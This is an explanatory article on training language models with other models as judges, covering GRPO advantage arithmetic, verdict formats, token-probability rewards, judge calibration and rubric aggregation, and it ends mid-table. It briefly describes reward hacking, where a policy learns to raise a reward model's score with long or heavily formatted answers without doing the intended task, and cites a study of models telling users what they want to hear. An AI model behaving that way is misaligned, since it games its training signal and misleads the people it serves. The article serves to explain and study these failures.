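# Using language models as graders and reward sources for training other language models

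## How can one language model's judgement train another?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. They then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, something scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The scores can come from people, from a program that checks the result, or from a second language model that grades each answer. A grading model costs far less than a panel of experts and can grade work that no simple program can check, but it also makes mistakes, and training can pass them on to the model being trained.

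The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *judge* is the model that returns a verdict on the policy's answers. A *verifier* is anything that returns a verdict on an answer, including a judge, a fixed rule or a suite of software tests. The *reward* is the number the policy is trained to increase.

### One training step

Much of the work on judges uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. In each step, the policy (the model being trained) samples several answers to a prompt, such as a patient's question about mixing two medicines. Because sampling involves chance, one answer may warn of a dangerous interaction and another may miss it. Each answer is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt make up a *group*. The judge's verdict on each rollout becomes that rollout's reward. The algorithm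 then computes an *advantage* for each rollout, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It adjusts the policy to make the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable. The original *DeepSeekMath* run used groups of 64 answers and drew its questions from a pool of about 144,000.

The judge scores the policy's attempts but doesn't write an example answer for it to copy. The policy therefore learns only which of its own attempts scored better, and it learns nothing from a step in which every attempt in the group gets the same score.

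Comparing attempts with each other also reduces the memory and compute GRPO needs. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. It keeps PPO's main limit on how far an update moves the policy. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, the algorithm stops rewarding further movement in the same direction. GRPO also applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself.

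Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so when one bad sentence causes a low score, training also lowers the probability of the good sentences around it.

### A group worked by hand

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the advantage of rollout i in a group of G rollouts as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the rollout's reward, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from μ.

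Suppose the judge gives four answers rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The squared differences from that average are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09. Their mean is 0.045, and the square root of 0.045 is about 0.212. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by 0.212.

| Reward | Distance from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.41 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
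| 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.41 |

Training pushes the policy towards the top answer and away from the bottom one, and the two middle answers have no effect. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on a convention. Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G, which makes the advantages of the top and bottom answers 1.22 and −1.22.

The formula discards the overall level of the judge's scores and the scale of the differences between them. Subtracting 0.3 from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that is equally harsh to every answer does no damage. Rewards of 0.62, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.60 again give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although a gap of 0.01 may be only noise in the judge.

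If all four answers receive 0.6, every distance is zero and so is the standard deviation, so the formula gives 0/0. Shen and colleagues explain that software either adds a small constant to the denominator or skips the group, and that both choices give an advantage of zero and leave the policy unchanged, whether the four answers were all excellent or all dreadful. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this happens whenever a prompt is so easy that every rollout passes or so hard that every rollout fails. A judge that gives the same middling mark most of the time has a similar effect, and the developer still pays for the rollouts and the grading.

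Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the spread. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division introduces a bias by giving larger advantages to questions whose answers score nearly alike. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a lone right answer among 64 has an advantage of 7.9, while a right answer in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Some researchers propose dropping the division, which changes these advantages to 0.98 and 0.5. The rare success on a hard question, arguably the most useful answer in the batch, then loses much of its extra weight. The update rule in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's technical report on its model of that name, subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the spread.

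### Where the reward comes from

None of this arithmetic depends on what produced the rewards. Besides a judge, developers draw on two other sources.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a reward model trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a network to give the preferred answer the higher score. During reinforcement learning, the network replaces the people, giving each rollout a single score. The method works wherever people can state a preference, but *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview of the field, lists several weaknesses. RLHF needs a great many comparisons. The standard it applies is implicit in the comparisons as a whole, so nobody can read or edit it. The network can also learn incidental patterns in the data and so favour long or heavily formatted answers, for example, which the policy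 then learns to produce. Raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*.

A rule or test avoids much of that. A program compares the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution, or runs submitted code against test cases. Such checks are difficult to fool, which according to Wolfe lets developers train for longer and on more data with less risk of instability. However, the method works only for tasks with a clear answer that a program can recognise. Even on those tasks, the program misses errors in anything it doesn't check, so a correct number at the end of a muddled derivation passes.

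A language model judge follows written instructions. It can score one answer, compare two, or grade against an expert's reference answer, and a developer can change the standard by rewriting the prompt instead of collecting new comparisons. This flexibility explains why developers use model judges in medicine, law, writing and dialogue. A good reply to a patient can take many forms, and its quality depends on whether it asks about the right symptom or admits uncertainty where it should. Two competent lawyers may reach opposite conclusions in equally good memoranda. A short story has no answer key, and the quality of a conversational reply depends on what the user said earlier. String comparison can't assess these qualities, but a language model can at least read the text and apply a standard to it.

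Language model judges have well-known weaknesses. Wolfe notes that they tend to favour the first answer in a pair, longer answers, and text they produced themselves, and that their scores tend to cluster at a few points on the scale. Judges also grade poorly on problems they cannot solve themselves, which matters most in expert fields such as medicine, where the case for using them is otherwise strong. Small changes in a judge's prompt can also change its scores.

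*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, compares the three sources. Rules are precise but narrow. Reward models that output only a score are steady and take little compute to run, but they are easier to exploit. Judges are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. Zhipu presents this as engineering experience, without measurements. The comparison is consistent with Wolfe's list, since a judge can have exploitable biases and still be harder to exploit than a reward model that outputs only a score. The noise matters because, as the arithmetic above shows, GRPO can turn a small random gap between two scores into a full-sized update to the policy.

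Calling a judge a *probabilistic verifier* can mean two things. It can mean that the judge returns a score that can be read as a probability, such as a 0.8 chance that the answer is correct, instead of a flat yes or no. It can also mean that the judge is fallible, accepting some bad answers and rejecting some good ones. A judge can have either property without the other. One that only answers yes or no still makes mistakes, and one that reports 0.8 may be right far more or far less often than 80 per cent of the time.

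Many developers now give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one prompt, each weighted by importance. For the question about mixing medicines, a rubric might ask whether the answer names the interaction, tells the patient when to seek urgent help, and avoids recommending a specific dose. The judge checks the criteria, and the weighted results determine the reward. These narrow questions rely less on the judge's general impression, and a doctor can read the list and correct it. Wolfe cites HealthBench, a medical test set for which physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation.

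### From Constitutional AI to rubric rewards

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did much to establish training on a model's judgement. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote around ten principles in plain language, had a model produce pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and asked a model which answer better satisfied a given principle. They combined these choices with human labels for helpfulness to train a standard preference model, which then supplied the reward during reinforcement learning. The judging model only labelled data beforehand and did not score rollouts itself. The team called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

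Before relying on a model's labels, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better answer in 438 pairs where it was already known. Large models were significantly more accurate when they reasoned in writing before choosing. Accuracy rose slightly more when the researchers sampled five chains of reasoning and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each choice. This was an early case of treating a model's verdict as a probability. Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants and rated the one trained on AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human feedback alone.

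After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, researchers who evaluated models began to prompt strong models to grade other models' open-ended answers, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They found that the grades agreed closely with those of human raters, despite the judges' biases. Prompts for judges then became more detailed, first listing separate criteria and later criteria for each question, until they were effectively rubrics.

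In 2025 the paper *Rubrics as Rewards* used these rubrics in the training loop. As Wolfe recounts, it used about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Larger models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. A small judge, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the answers of a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO. Rule-based rewards are a special case of this set-up, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check. The larger change from 2022 is that the judge now scores the policy's answers during training, so its errors and any corrections to its prompt affect the policy directly.

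### What developers reported in 2026

Developers have since used judge rewards to train large released models, and three Chinese companies describe how. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the most thorough switch. DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that they can check. For other tasks, it replaced reward models that output only a score with rubric-guided training data and a *generative reward model*, the industry's usual name for a judge that writes its evaluation as text. The policy itself serves as this judge, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train its judging alongside its answering. The company says this gives robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations, but it reports no comparison run to support the claim.

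A policy that grades its own work may favour its own text. Within a GRPO group, this bias does less harm than one might expect, because every rollout comes from the same policy and a uniform bonus for familiar text cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average. Subtracting the average does not help with errors that the policy cannot recognise when it grades. Answers with such an error score as well as answers without it, so the scores do not train the policy to avoid it.

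The judge's influence on the finished DeepSeek model is also indirect. DeepSeek used GRPO to train specialist models in separate domains, then trained one final model to match the token probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on text the final model had written.

*GLM-5* describes how Zhipu AI combines rules, reward models and judge models to reward answers on general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play. The team also used answers by human experts as examples of style, because a model optimised only on model-written text drifted towards verbose and formulaic prose. For reasoning tasks, judge models or other evaluation systems, chosen to suit each domain and data source, give each answer a pass-or-fail reward.

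Moonshot AI has language-model judges give finer grades than pass or fail, because it believes pass-or-fail verdicts miss differences in quality that users notice. According to *Kimi K2.5*, rules supply the reward wherever a solution can be checked, and judges score general tasks on qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the look of a generated document. Moonshot also applies judges to checked results, including those of coding and search agents, so two programs that both pass their tests can earn different rewards. It uses several alternative rubrics, suited to different kinds of task, to make any single one harder to exploit.

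## How does a judge turn its reading of an answer into a number?

GRPO needs one number for each rollout, but a judge produces text. The developer decides what kind of verdict to ask for and how to convert it into a reward. These decisions affect how often two rollouts in a group receive the same reward. Tied rollouts get the same advantage, so the policy learns nothing about which was better.

### Forms of verdict and their cost

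The simplest verdict is yes or no. The judge reads the prompt, one answer and a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Grading a group of eight rollouts takes eight judge calls, or 80 if the judge checks ten rubric criteria in separate calls.

A rating allows more levels without needing more judge calls. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which studies why models tell users what they want to hear, used a judge's score from 1 to 5 and set the reward to (score − 1)/4, so a 3 became 0.5. One run had 1,000 training steps with 128 answers each, so it needed about 128,000 judge calls. The rescaling doesn't change GRPO's advantages, but it does change how much the rating counts if the developer adds it to another reward.

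Ratings still tie often, because judges use only part of the scale. *IdeaReward* (2026) tested judges on research ideas and found that those limited to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas the same score in more than 40 to 60 per cent of pairs. The rate varies with the judge and the task. In *IRPM* (2026), a judge trained to rate single answers tied on 8.2 per cent of pairs.

The judge can instead compare two answers side by side. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that this becomes more useful as training proceeds. As the policy improves, its answers become more alike, and their ratings fall in a narrow range such as 0.8 to 0.9. In an example from the paper's training runs, repeated ratings of the same answer varied about as much as ratings of different answers. GRPO divides by the spread of the ratings, so it turns this noise into full-sized advantages.

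When a judge compares rollouts in pairs, each rollout's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Because judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, developers usually run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs, so comparing them all takes 56 calls to the judge.

A tournament reduces that number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried five formats while training agents to plan trips, and settled on a seeded knockout. The policy writes one of the eight answers by always choosing its most probable token. The judge compares this answer with the other seven to produce a provisional ranking. A knockout of seven matches follows, with the top seed facing the bottom seed so that strong answers don't eliminate each other early. The reward is

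r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

where N is the size of the group and the winner has rank 0. The knockout uses 14 comparisons instead of 28 and trained almost as good a policy. Its plans won 32.5 per cent of comparisons with a fixed baseline, against 32.9 per cent after training on all pairs.

In the main experiment, the tournament-trained policy had a win rate of 41.8 per cent, against 16.4 per cent for GRPO with ratings. That gap overstates the benefit of comparing answers rather than rating them, because the tournament judge also read each agent's reasoning and tool use, while the rating judge read only the final answer.

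One call to the judge can also rank a whole group of rollouts. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), the judge reads all the rollouts that have passed an automatic check and sorts them into tiers. Each rollout's score is the share of the others that it beats, with a tie counting as half. If the judge puts A first, B and C tied behind it, and D last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The prompt is long because it has to hold every rollout.

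Developers can convert ordinary scores into ranks without extra resources. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) kept only the order of the scores from a conventional reward model. It gave the best rollout an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values between them. Model judges preferred the resulting policies to those trained with GRPO during most stages of training.

| Verdict | Reward | Judge calls for eight rollouts |
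|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 or 0 | 8 |
| Rating | Rescaled score | 8 |
| Every pair, in both orders | Share of comparisons won | 56 |
| Seeded knockout, in both orders | Final rank | 28 |
| One ranking of the whole group | Share of other answers beaten | 1 |

A strict ranking of eight rollouts always gives the best an advantage of 1.53 and the worst −1.53 under GRPO's formula, even if all eight are equally good. Tiers avoid this because a judge can put all eight in the same tier, which produces no update.

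### Reading probabilities from the verdict token

A judge's written verdict leaves out much of what the model computed. Software that can read the probabilities behind the verdict token can use them as the reward without another call. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula

p(yes) = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)]

where each P adds up the different ways of writing the word, such as "Yes" and "YES". If the judge puts 0.72 on yes tokens, 0.18 on no tokens and the remaining 0.10 on anything else, p(yes) is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8. Answers with a p(yes) of 0.95 and 0.6 would usually both receive a written "yes", and the probabilities separate them. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used a verifier's confidence in this way as a reward in reinforcement learning, across subjects where answers vary too much for a fixed rule.

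The same probabilities also give the log-odds,

log p(yes) − log p(no)

which is 0 when the judge is evenly split and 1.39 when p(yes) is 0.8. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they spread out values that crowd together near 1. With three rollouts in a group, the two methods give the same order but different advantages:

| p(yes) | Advantage from p(yes) | Log-odds | Advantage from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
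| 0.5 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 4.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.999 | 0.73 | 6.91 | 1.07 |

If the reward is the judge's probability, training treats answers scored 0.99 and 0.999 as nearly equal. If the reward is the log-odds, training strongly favours the second answer, which helps only if the gap between the scores reflects a real difference in quality. Log-odds stretch differences near 0 and 1, so summing them across a rubric also gives some criteria more influence than others.

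For ratings, the corresponding number is the expected score, the sum of each score times its probability:

E = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose a judge rates two answers out of 10, and 7 is the likeliest score for both.

| Score | Probability for answer A | Probability for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expected score | 7.2 | 6.8 |

The most likely score is 7 for both answers, but the expected score is 7.2 for answer A and 6.8 for answer B. If these were the only two rollouts in the group, using expected scores would change their advantages from 0 and 0 to 1 and −1. Expected scores of 7.01 and 6.99 would produce the same advantages, so breaking ties this way helps only if the answer with the slightly higher score is better more often than not.

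Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the expected value of a judge's verdict agreed with human preferences more often than the likeliest verdict in 92 of 120 cases, across four judges and several ways of asking for a verdict. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's likeliest ratings tied on 17 per cent of pairs, and the expected score picked the preferred answer in 72 per cent of those ties. On a 99-point scale, ties between the likeliest ratings rose to 20 per cent.

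A larger and newer judge, Qwen3-235B, showed a similar gain in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). It averaged 0.744 on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, with expected scores and 0.698 with the most likely scores. On a second test, expected scores matched individual human choices slightly more often but correlated slightly less with human rankings.

Taking the expected value over the possible scores works best when each score is a single token. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) explains that a model may write 3.8 as three tokens, "3", "." and "8", so the probability of the first token doesn't represent the whole score. Whole numbers from 1 to 5 avoid this problem, but targets of 3.6 and 4.4 would both round to 4. The expected value over the five tokens can be fractional, so it can still distinguish the two.

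### When the judge reasons first

Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Once a judge has concluded in writing that the answer is wrong, "no" is almost certain to follow. The probability of the verdict token then reflects how clearly the verdict follows from that reasoning, and doesn't account for the chance that the judge would have reasoned differently on another attempt.

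Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with expected scores also fell with reasoning, from 79.3 per cent to 72.7 per cent. These judges date from 2024 or earlier and wrote only brief explanations, so the accuracy result may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

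Averaging over several chains of reasoning, as Bai and colleagues did in their 2022 tests, recovers the lost uncertainty. With K chains, the reward is

r = (1/K) Σ p(yes | reasoning k)

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, applied this method with K = 32. They trained small Gemma models to check a solution in writing and then state whether it was correct. In one example, a solution overlooked the word "each" in a question about the price of streaming services. A conventional verifier that output only a score gave the wrong solution 0.999, while the averaged written checks gave it 0.0015. They used the scores to choose the best of several solutions, which raised the share of grade-school mathematics problems solved from 73 to 93.4 per cent. They did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, but later work used the method for this.

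Repeated sampling also works when a provider hides token probabilities. The developer samples the verdict several times and uses the share of yes answers as the reward. Eight samples allow only nine possible rewards, from 0/8 to 8/8, and if the true share is 0.8, the estimate is typically off by about 0.14. For ratings, *IRPM* reports that averaging eight sampled scores substantially reduced exact ties. Each sample requires another call to the judge, and averaging cannot remove an error that the judge makes every time.

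### Are the probabilities right?

A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Judges are mostly poorly calibrated. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstated their accuracy.

The error in a judge's probability depends on how the developer obtains it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a judge on 490 pairs of answers. The judge's written estimates of the probability that answer A was better were off by 0.12 on average, while its token probabilities were off by 0.27. Most of the token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. Where they averaged 0.03, answer A was better 31 per cent of the time.

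Overconfidence does no harm in GRPO if it raises every probability in a group by the same amount, but it does if it pushes every probability close to 0 or 1, because the rewards then behave much like yes-or-no verdicts. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that verdict probabilities rose above 0.999 when judges had to answer in JSON, a format developers often use because software can easily read it.

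They also found a worse failure in three Qwen3.5 judges, which tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Between a random correct verdict and a random incorrect one, a useful confidence measure should be higher for the correct one more than half the time. For these judges, it was higher only 32 to 49 per cent of the time. Using such a judge's probabilities as rewards, instead of its verdicts, would tend to produce more extreme rewards when the judge is wrong than when it is right.

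Developers can correct a judge's probabilities with labelled examples. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a simple linear model to predict from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right, which avoids sampling the judge repeatedly. But a correction fitted on one kind of task may not work on another, which *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) investigates. A developer who trains a policy on many subjects would need to check the correction on each.

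### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combined expected scores, repetition and separate criteria in one reward:

R = (1/CK) Σ Σ Σ p(v) φ(v)

The judge reads two attempts at a task and scores each on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters because each letter is a single token. In the formula, p(v) is the probability of score token v, and φ(v) is the number that token stands for. The sums run over C criteria, K repetitions and G possible score tokens.

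The team tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. They measured accuracy as how often the judge scored a successful attempt above a failed one. Increasing the number of score tokens from 1 to 20 raised accuracy from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent, and increasing the number of readings from 1 to 16 raised it from 74.7 to 77.5. Judging on a single criterion gave 75.2 to 76.4 per cent, depending on the criterion, and averaging three criteria gave 78.3. When the judge reported only its most likely score, it gave both attempts the same score in 26.7 per cent of pairs after one reading and 5.5 per cent after 16. Using expected scores produced no ties.

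In one example of what happens to the ties, two agents rewrote a slow database query, and only one properly checked that the new query returned the same results. The judge scored the pair 100 times.

| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

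Expected scores turned most ties into correct preferences and a substantial minority into wrong ones. In training, a wrong preference does more harm than a tie because it pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Expected scores are still worth using here because correct preferences outnumber wrong ones by 54 with 20 levels, compared with 12 for the most likely score.

To rank many attempts, Kwok and colleagues use a *probabilistic pivot tournament*. They arrange the N attempts in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours, so that every attempt appears once in each position in the prompt. The k attempts with the best results become pivots, and the judge compares every other attempt with each pivot and the pivots with each other. This takes at most

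N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons. For 20 attempts and three pivots the formula gives 74, against 190 for every pair. Choosing an attempt at random solved 52.6 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks. The tournament with three pivots raised this to 66.2 per cent, and comparing every pair gave 67.4.

Each comparison adds a fraction of a win to both attempts, according to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

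Since R runs from 0 to 1, even a perfect attempt gets only 0.73 of a win against a worthless one. The fractions are useful for ranking, but they are not calibrated probabilities.

The team ran two reinforcement learning experiments. In the first, a robot policy learned one task from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, using the soft actor-critic algorithm. A judge estimated the robot's progress from ten frames of each attempt, and the team added these estimates to the usual reward for success. Over five runs, the policy reached the same success rates in an average of about 1.8 times fewer steps than with the usual reward alone, and its average final success rate was 0.76 instead of 0.69.

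The second experiment trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, in groups of 16 answers. The usual reward depended on the correctness and format of the answer, so the model could learn little from a group in which every answer was wrong. The team used the pivot tournament to compare the reasoning in each group and added the result to the reward with a weight of 0.1. Over three runs, this reduced the training steps needed to reach a given accuracy by about 10 per cent.

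The two experiments show that adding a judge's reward can speed up training, but neither included a judge that gave ordinary whole-number scores, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from expected scores. The step count also excludes the computation used for judging. Even with a single pivot, a group of 16 takes 29 comparisons, or nearly 1,900 for each batch of 64 groups, which is a lot of extra computation for 10 per cent fewer steps.

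Some providers do not reveal token probabilities. To work around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write its reasoning about two attempts, then passed that text to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score probabilities they could read. This method judged 80.1 per cent of pairs correctly in a single reading, compared with 74.9 per cent for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

### Which verdicts train better policies?

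Most of these comparisons test how well a judge ranks existing answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, varied the form of the verdict and measured the resulting policies. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, sampling eight answers per question. The judge, either the small Qwen2.5-3B or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B, checked the answers against a rubric. A stronger reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded each trained policy on two test sets in its subject. With two policies, two judges and four test sets, there are 16 comparisons for each choice.

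Ratings from 0 to 10 beat true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce a result at least this good 23 per cent of the time, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The pattern is clearer when the results are separated by judge, with ratings winning seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B and three of eight with the smaller judge. The largest gain with GPT-OSS-20B was from 0.557 to 0.589.

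Ties may explain the difference. If every verdict is true or false, a rubric with four equally weighted criteria allows only five different rewards, so a group of eight answers must contain ties. Whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 allow 41 different rewards. In the experiments, ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. In seven of the eight, they also reduced the share of groups in which every answer received the same reward, so more groups contributed to training.

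Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models and found that the ratings were not more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the stronger models less when it gave ratings than when it gave true-or-false verdicts, although its ratings trained better policies. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because a rating that is off by one point gets most of the credit, while a wrong true-or-false verdict gets none.

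The team also varied when the judge explained its verdict. Asking for the verdict before the critique produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings, including all eight with the smaller judge. The researchers suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, mistakes in the critique may lead it to the wrong verdict. This cannot fully explain the results, because asking for a verdict and then a critique also beat asking for a verdict alone in 12 of 16 settings, and in neither case could a critique affect the verdict. Asking for a later critique may itself change how the judge decides, or some of the difference may be chance.

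Ties do not explain this result, because with the smaller judge, writing the critique first produced the fewest ties in every setting but still trained worse policies. In one medical run with GPT-OSS-20B, asking for the verdict alone left 69.4 per cent of pairs tied and 38.8 per cent of groups with identical rewards, compared with 34.8 and 6.2 per cent when the critique came first. The resulting policies scored almost the same on both medical tests. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single run for each setting, but they suggest that many groups can have identical rewards without making the policy much worse.

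The last choice was whether to check one criterion per call or all of them together. For eight rollouts and a rubric of ten criteria, separate checks take 80 calls instead of eight. Separate checks trained the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, and combining them increased tied pairs in seven of eight settings. Combining the checks affected the smaller judge most. On science questions answered by Qwen3-1.7B, its share of tied pairs rose from 26.3 to 63.6 per cent, and the trained policy's score on one test fell from 0.516 to 0.494. This judge also marked more criteria as met when given the whole list, especially those in the early and middle parts of the rubric. GPT-OSS-20B was affected much less, so a developer with a capable judge loses little by combining the checks.

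A smaller trial used Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. Ratings did best on three of the four test sets, and giving the verdict before the critique worked better than the reverse order on three. Separate checks did better on two sets, and combined checks on the other two.

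## How are verdicts on many criteria added into one score?

A rubric with ten criteria produces ten verdicts on each rollout. Most developers combine them in a weighted sum. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write the reward as

r = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ (positive wₖ)

where vₖ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion k holds for the answer and 0 if not, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so an answer with that fault loses points. An answer that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1.

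*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a training question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first because correcting too fast is risky.

Suppose answer A recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no arithmetic. Answer B calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and advises giving all of it, without a warning.

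| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Notes severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | 2 | 0 |
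| Does not mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | 11 | 7 |

The positive weights add up to 22, so the rewards are 0.50 and 0.32. Answer B gives a dose five times too high but still earns nearly a third of the marks, because points for arithmetic partly offset the missing safety advice.

The wording of a criterion has to match the sign of its weight. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) includes an example rubric for chest pain that gives a weight of −2 to "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions". Under the formula, a safe answer would lose two points.

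*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different denominator. Its reward gives credit for each fault an answer avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Answers A and B would then get 12/23 and 8/23, or 0.52 and 0.35. This shifts and rescales every total in the group in the same way, so GRPO's usual advantages don't change.

Raising negative totals to 0, or clipping them, can change the advantages because a bad answer and a much worse one can then get the same reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) clips its reward this way. HealthBench, where physicians give each criterion between −10 and 10 points, clips only the average over all conversations, so a single conversation can score below zero (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

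### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum *explicit aggregation*. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge is given the answer and the whole rubric and returns one overall rating, so the judge determines how much each criterion counts. This differs from checking all the criteria in a single call, which still returns a verdict on each.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with explicit and with implicit aggregation, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For explicit aggregation they set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they worded so that avoiding the pitfall earned points. For implicit aggregation the judge gave a rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but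 brittle and hard to tune.

A policy trained with implicit aggregation beat one trained on ratings from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. The relative gain was up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both judges used the same scale, so the rubric accounts for the gain. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31 per cent may reflect that model's own preferences. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers.

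Rubrics helped most when the judge was weak. Adding the rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent with the small Qwen-7B-Instruct as judge, and from 25.3 to 27.9 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than a separate rubric for each prompt.

A newer comparison in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) shows a larger difference between the two methods. The South Korean company NAVER trained a medical model for 200 steps with each. HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional are two versions of the medical test.

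| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
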